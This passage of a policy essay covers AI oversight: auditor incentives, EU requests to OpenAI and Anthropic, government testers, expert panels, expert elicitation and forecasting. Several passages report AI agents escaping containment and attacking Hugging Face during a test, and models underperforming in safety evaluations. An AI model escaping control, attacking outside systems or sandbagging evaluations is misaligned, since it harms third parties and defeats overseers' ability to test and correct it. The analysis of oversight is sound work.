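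The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who presumably wants to be rehired the next year. A ban on financial interests doesn't remove that motive. There is some protection in the fact that an auditor who approves a company shortly before a scandal would lose other clients. For stronger protection, a state could assign auditors itself and charge developers for them. The auditors that companies promised to use in the White House accord may have the same conflict of interest, and no law backs that promise. DLA Piper says the effect of the Illinois audits remains to be seen, and nobody can measure it before 2028.

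### The European Commission's questions

The EU requires makers of very capable models to have outside experts test them and to monitor the models after release, as Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This comes closer than the American laws to combining a duty to test with a duty to disclose, so a developer can't legally protect itself by staying ignorant of its models' risks. The Commission can also demand documents and fine a company whose answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the answers aren't good enough, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

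The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents companies that the office supervises.) According to Mondaq, the Commission questioned about 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and asked them about that and about copyright. This is narrower than the broad safety inquiry that news reports suggested. The Commission sent separate questions about security, outside testing and monitoring to developers it didn't name.

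On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If she is right, better monitoring would help more than a stricter duty to report, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

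Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step, after which the Commission can open an investigation, though some newspapers already called this an investigation. In early November her staff were still analysing the first set of answers. The specific questions went out almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it's hard to see how the answers could have informed that release.

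The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest its reach. Some think it covers only models already on the market, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On the official's reading, the Act doesn't cover an escape that the developer stops before it affects the EU market. Regulators may learn more from such cases than from any others, because they show a danger before it has hurt anyone.

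The Commission doesn't want to depend only on what companies tell it. It is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That would stop developers from choosing a convenient test. The Commission will also need people who can run the tests. Some time before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to supervise companies that can each move more than 100 employees to safety work at once, as Anthropic did in November.

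### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test models. Their specialists are paid with public money, so they don't earn more from a clean result. The institutes also help with the underinvestment that Stephenson described, because an official who would never arrange a test can use one that an institute has already run.

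Both institutes depend largely on developers agreeing to give them access to models, and the American order of June 2026 didn't change that. In the EU, developers must give the Commission access to a model where it needs it. Voluntary access has the same weakness as voluntary disclosure, because a developer that expects a bad result can offer the model late or not at all. An institute could counter this by publishing which models it was allowed to test and for how long. Anyone could then see which developers had refused, and refusing would start to look suspicious.

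Voluntary access also makes capture more likely. An institute that publishes a damning report may receive the developer's next model only two days before release, and its staff know this when they write the report. But developers also benefit from a good relationship, since government testers can find flaws that the company missed and can bring classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. This gives the institute some bargaining power, though less than a law would.

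The letter to Burnham shows that an institute's judgement can reach a head of government within a day. It is much harder to find out whether a test has changed a launch. If testers find a problem and the developer fixes it before release, the public sees only the fixed model. Researchers could measure the effect if the institutes recorded what each developer planned before the test and what it did afterwards, but no such measure exists yet.

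In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see all thirty tests instead of the twenty the company publishes, as well as near misses and internal models customers never use. Timing is the greatest weakness of a yearly audit, but an embedded evaluator would be there before anyone decided on a launch, so the findings could arrive in time to inform the decision.

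AI evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to see things the company's way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants, so it moves them to another site after several years. AI evaluators could rotate too. But nuclear inspectors work for the government and the plant can't remove them, whereas an AI evaluator admitted under a voluntary pledge can lose access as soon as the company changes its mind. The evaluators' usefulness will therefore depend on things such as who pays them, what they may publish, and whether they can take an urgent warning to a government without the company's consent. There is no measure yet of what they have found or changed.

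### Panels that assess the evidence

Governments also need someone to interpret these tests and reports. Three international bodies do this for AI, and they choose their experts differently. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, but the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its writers decide on the text. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two from the same country or institution. The General Assembly appoints them on the Secretary-General's recommendation after an open call.

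The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel on 1 June 2026 after an open call. During their two-year term, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish their interests. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these 30 countries gets one to three experts if suitable people apply.

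National quotas could easily use up half the seats. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to choose the best specialists instead, especially people who test models independently of the companies. But independent testers often need a contract with a developer to get access to its models, which could disqualify them from the panel. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament and wrote before the Commission had chosen anyone, so he was objecting to the rules, not the members. But the quotas may make national governments more willing to trust the panel.

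The three bodies also handle disagreement differently. The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't take votes. Where experts disagree, it describes the disagreement, so a minister learns that the question is open but usually not how many experts hold each view. The UN panel is allowed to summarise evidence but not to recommend policies. This keeps arguments about what governments should do out of its reports, though its members can still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

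The EU panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model or impose extra duties on its developer. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Only a third of the members, or 20, must agree to ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

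A majority vote can hide a danger that the members' own estimates would reveal. Suppose 28 members put the chance that a model is dangerous at 40 percent and the other 32 put it at 5 percent. If each votes for an alert only above 10 percent, the alert fails, even though their average estimate is 21 percent, more than twice that threshold. The legal test may be easier to meet than a 10 percent threshold, because members need only a reason to suspect a risk, and someone at 5 percent could honestly vote yes. The documents the panel's secretariat must publish include opinions and declarations of interest, but not vote counts or minority views. Publishing each member's probability, without names if necessary, would give the Commission much more information and take the panel very little work.

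Agreement between the bodies is less informative because their memberships overlap. Bengio, for example, also sits on the EU panel, so if the panel reaches the same conclusion as the *International AI Safety Report*, an official should give the two less weight than two independent opinions.

All three bodies can fall behind the technology. The Commission invited applications for its panel in June 2025 and appointed the members almost a year later. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by that meeting, on 23 November 2026, members had contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic but were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* has addressed the same problem with short updates between its yearly editions. A slow panel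 can still be useful on questions that change slowly, such as how to tell whether a test is any good, but officials making a decision about a model that comes out next month will have to rely on whoever has already tested it.

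## Methods meant to improve judgement

Even with test results, incident reports and a scientific panel's opinion, an official still has to judge how large the risk is. Training helps a little, as Friedman's two-minute lesson did for security officials. More ambitious methods change how experts make their estimates, or bring in people and AI systems with a record of accurate forecasts.

### Getting numbers out of experts

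Structured expert elicitation collects estimates from specialists without letting the most senior or talkative one decide. Safety engineers have long used it to estimate things they can't measure directly, such as the chance of a severe accident at a nuclear plant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to criminals who use AI, asking human experts about one scenario in which fairly capable attackers lock a small company's files and demand a ransom.

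The organisers first choose the experts and break the question into parts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers split the question of how much worse AI would make ransomware into ten quantities, including the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at various steps and the damage per attack. The experts saw an estimate of each quantity without AI, then estimated it for five imaginary AI models of increasing ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each model was defined by the hardest task it could solve in a standard test of hacking skill.

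Each expert then works alone and gives four numbers for every estimate: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies within the range. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), this format is meant to reduce overconfidence. Presumably it works by making experts consider why their best guess could be too high or too low.

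The experts then see each other's numbers and reasons and revise their own in private, as in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks. In the ransomware study, superforecasters first led the experts in an online discussion of their answers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study with the same procedure, says the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach a consensus.

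Finally, the organisers combine the answers. Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight. They could instead have given more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. If one expert puts an attack's chance of success at 10 percent and another at 40, equal weights give 25 percent. If the first expert gets three times the weight of the second, the result is 17.5 percent. Such weighting would have changed the 2022 tournament's estimates of long-term risk very little, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar answers.

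### How far the experts diverged

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imaginary AI became more capable. The contrast may be partly arithmetic, since a probability can't exceed 100 percent but a number of attackers can grow without limit. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

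Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with eight equally informed colleagues should usually be less sure. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some of them hardly adjusted at all. (This doesn't prove that they were overconfident, because the outlier may have been right.)

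In an earlier study, two panels estimated the chance that a criminal group using AI would succeed in developing malware. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate in *Scalable Delphi* that the panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. A government that had paid for only one of the panels could not have known about this difference.

Breaking a risk into steps can also magnify disagreement. Suppose an attack needs five successful steps. An expert who gives each step an 80 percent chance implies that 33 percent of attacks succeed, while one who gives each step 90 percent implies 59 percent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But ten inputs form 45 pairs, and somebody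 would have to estimate how each pair is related.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. They published the figures so that critics could find out where they disagree, which seems a good reason. Two officials may both say that AI makes ransomware much worse, then discover that one expects more attackers and the other expects larger ransoms, problems that call for different defences.

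### Language models as stand-ins

Elicitation is slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, by which time the AI model being assessed may be out of date. Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for nine scenarios, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary specialists, including a malware analyst.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Claude also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, although it was told that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker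 one could.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more widely. On the malware questions, a panel run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of the human panels, closer than the two human panels were to each other. They also had simulated panels predict how well various AI agents had done on hacking tests, which could be checked against the actual results. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 points, compared with 12 to 20 for predictions that used the average of the other agents.

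That is a good result on a fairly easy question. Predicting what criminals will do with an AI agent is much harder than predicting its test score from the scores of similar agents. The language models' agreement with human experts isn't independent confirmation, because the models learned from much of the same literature.

A simulated panel is also less varied than it seems. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after seeing each other's answers. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement is a poor guide to how uncertain the answer is. An official would learn more by asking models from several companies.

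The best argument for simulated expert panels is that researchers can easily repeat them. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, most of the simulated experts misread a question about the size of ransoms and included victims who pay nothing in their averages. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. Doing the same with nine human specialists would have required another round of appointments.

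### Forecasting inside government

Some governments have set up permanent forecasting platforms, where forecasters build up a record that anyone with access can check. From 2010, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points instead of money to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 60 percent of the payout implied a chance of about 60 percent. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

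Samotin and colleagues say the market was more accurate than traditional reports, a conclusion that comes from Stastny and Lehner's work. The commentary *Too soon to tell* disputes that conclusion. Intelligence reports mostly use words, so somebody has to convert phrases like "probably" into percentages before the reports can be scored, and the conversion may cause some of their apparent error.

The agencies also paid for a forecasting competition, which the Good Judgment Project won. The project's forecasts were more accurate than the market's. The agencies circulated its training material to analysts, but none of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of an attempt to put its forecasts into a finished report.

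The US intelligence community's prediction market closed in 2020 because no office wanted responsibility for it. The National Intelligence Council took it over, then returned it to the agency that had developed it, whose leaders thought that running a finished system wasn't their job. When Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees how such projects could last, 60 percent cited bureaucratic obstacles, 56 percent cited decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48 percent cited ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent mentioned distrust of unfamiliar methods. One former analyst had thought the market's users were "people who were bored" and had no actual job. Another interviewee suspected that middle managers feared having their mistakes recorded.

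Philip Tetlock made a similar point about status at a conference in June 2026 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). When famous forecasters give explicit numbers, he said, "the best they can do is tie", and they may well lose status. They are safer saying "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. A minister who wants numbers from a respected adviser therefore probably has to insist on them. Sixty percent of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees wanted a similar rule, requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others feared that analysts would treat the rule as a formality.

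But ministers may not want the numbers. One interviewee said that most important decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. The regulator in the earlier example would restrict a model at either figure, but would make different choices at 5 and 15 percent. At the June conference, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said that researchers often start from the academic literature, but should start from the questions policymakers care about. For an AI regulator, that would mean working out which probability would change the decision before asking anyone for a forecast.

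Britain's version, Cosmic Bazaar, began in April 2020. In about its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, on subjects from Taiwan to Arctic ice, according to *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cited it as proof that governments could make such platforms work. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that the platform has since ended, though its forecasting work may restart.

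INFER, a forecasting platform outside government, has also closed. It said it supported the US intelligence agencies and the defence and state departments, and it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in September 2024. RAND (2024) wanted it to become the world's leading crowd forecasting operation on US government policy questions. Several thousand people contributed forecasts, which informed RAND's policy research, but RAND now keeps only an archive. The reasons for these two closures are less well documented than those for the American market's closure, so all three may not have failed in the same way.

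### Forecasting what a policy would do

A legislator deciding on an AI testing law needs to estimate how much the law would change the risk. Conditional forecasts seem to provide that estimate, because forecasters give one probability of a serious AI attack if the law passes and another if it doesn't. The American competition that the Good Judgment Project won already sought such forecasts, according to its official description, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*.

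A law's passage can itself be evidence of danger. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and legislators are more likely to pass the law if AI looks dangerous.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance of an attack without the law | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| Chance of an attack with the law | 15 percent | 1.5 percent |

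The law cuts the risk by a quarter whether AI is dangerous or fairly safe. But if the law passes, AI is probably dangerous, and the chance of an attack is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 1.5, or about 12 percent. If it fails, AI is probably fairly safe, and the chance is about 6 percent. Perfectly accurate forecasters would therefore report that attacks are about twice as likely if the law passes. A legislator who mistook this difference for the law's effect would vote against a law that reduces the risk.

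Forecasters could instead estimate the attack risk on the assumption that a coin toss decides whether the law passes. The correct answers are then about 8 percent with the law and 11 percent without it. Nobody can score these answers, because legislatures don't pass laws at random. But a regulator can randomize on a smaller scale, for example by choosing at random which AI models get a more thorough inspection. The difference between forecasts for models that get the inspection and models that don't would then be a prediction of the inspection's effect, and researchers could score both sets of forecasts.

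### AI forecasters

AI systems could make forecasts cheap enough for any official to request. On ForecastBench and in the Metaculus competition, the best now do about as well as top human forecasters. A few months before those results, Good Judgment collected superforecasters' objections to ForecastBench. They noted that the human scores come from 2024 and that the AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. They also noted that many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement.

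New scores also come out every two weeks, so an AI system could beat the superforecasters' score by luck. Suppose the best system is slightly worse than the superforecasters and has a 5 percent chance of beating their score in any one round. Over 26 independent rounds, it would have a 74 percent chance of doing so at least once.

The first objection applies less to the Metaculus competition, because people and AI systems forecast the same questions, so its near tie is the better evidence that AI has caught up. The objection about judgement still applies, since neither contest includes many questions about situations with hardly any data.

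AI models' forecasts about AI raise further problems. The company that trained a model may benefit from a reassuring forecast, and outsiders can't easily tell whether training has biased the model towards one. The model's information may also be out of date. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so without newer information its forecasts would not account for later progress. Some models also perform worse in safety evaluations than in other settings, so a model's estimate of its own abilities deserves some suspicion.

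Researchers could look for such problems by scoring AI forecasters separately on questions about AI, and by checking whether each one rates its own developer's models more favourably than a rival's. The questions would have to be about the future, since the answers to old ones may be in a model's training data.

### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

In 2026, critics within effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of this research, argued that forecasting is overrated and has changed few decisions. Some practitioners share the frustration. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* reports that the Bank of England and a British civil service team that trains 50,000 officials wanted workshops, but that its author couldn't find funding for them, while tens of millions went to research and platforms. The author was offering the workshops, so the account isn't neutral, but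 it fits what happened to the American market.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that much of its influence is confidential, but said it had informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities, advised senior US national security officials, and worked with British and American agencies. In the clearest public example, the 2022 tournament's forecast that AI would soon master most existing tests helped persuade Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to fund better tests. But the funder had also funded the institute's work, so it was an unusually receptive audience.

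The reply conceded that its author had been "underwhelmed" by how accurately experts and superforecasters predict AI progress, and that the institute had yet to identify whom to trust. It also argued that donors should compare forecasting with think tanks and public data projects, whose influence is just as hard to trace. One critic answered that claiming to have informed a policy doesn't show that the policy improved, and the chief executive agreed.

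Forecasting can be worth its cost even if it changes few decisions. If a programme costs $5 million a year and a better decision on AI is worth $500 million, one better decision in a century pays for it. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, making a similar argument about wars. He says that making forecasts about strategies one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions of dollars. But arithmetic like this could justify almost any research, and it assumes that somebody acts on the forecast.

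To close that gap, FAS wants policymakers' briefings to include forecasts, and it wants reviews of how those forecasts affected decisions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes fitting forecasting into the techniques that analysts already use. A ministry could also run an experiment in which officials write down their intended choice for each of a few hundred routine decisions, then receive a forecast for a random half of them. If the forecasts changed almost none of these choices, the critics would have a much stronger case.

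### Events without a precedent

Nobody has been able to check any of these methods against an AI catastrophe. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported that specialists struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate on. People who study cyberattacks share a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take, but there is no such catalogue for loss of control, so two panels might divide the same disaster into different steps and be unable to compare their answers.

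A panel can also add up only the scenarios it has thought of. Participants in the workshop suspected that many current models therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. This is a serious fault in a model meant to show that an AI system is safe enough, and a smaller one in a model that compares safeguards. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree about the damage but all rank one safeguard above another, an official can use the ranking. The official still wouldn't know how much to spend, and the models might agree only because they share a mistake.

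Some preparations depend less on an exact forecast. At the June conference, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said that disaster managers should assume a disaster will happen and measure success by the harm they prevent, for example if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. This approach works for a cyberattack on hospitals, where backups and spare staff save lives, but it is less helpful for a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond.

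Researchers could start by testing the methods on smaller events. From 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of AI incidents, and a panel, a crowd and an AI system could each forecast the next year's count. Accurate forecasts of small incidents would be encouraging, but the same methods might not forecast a catastrophe as well, because an AI system able to escape its developer's control permanently would differ from all the systems involved in those incidents.
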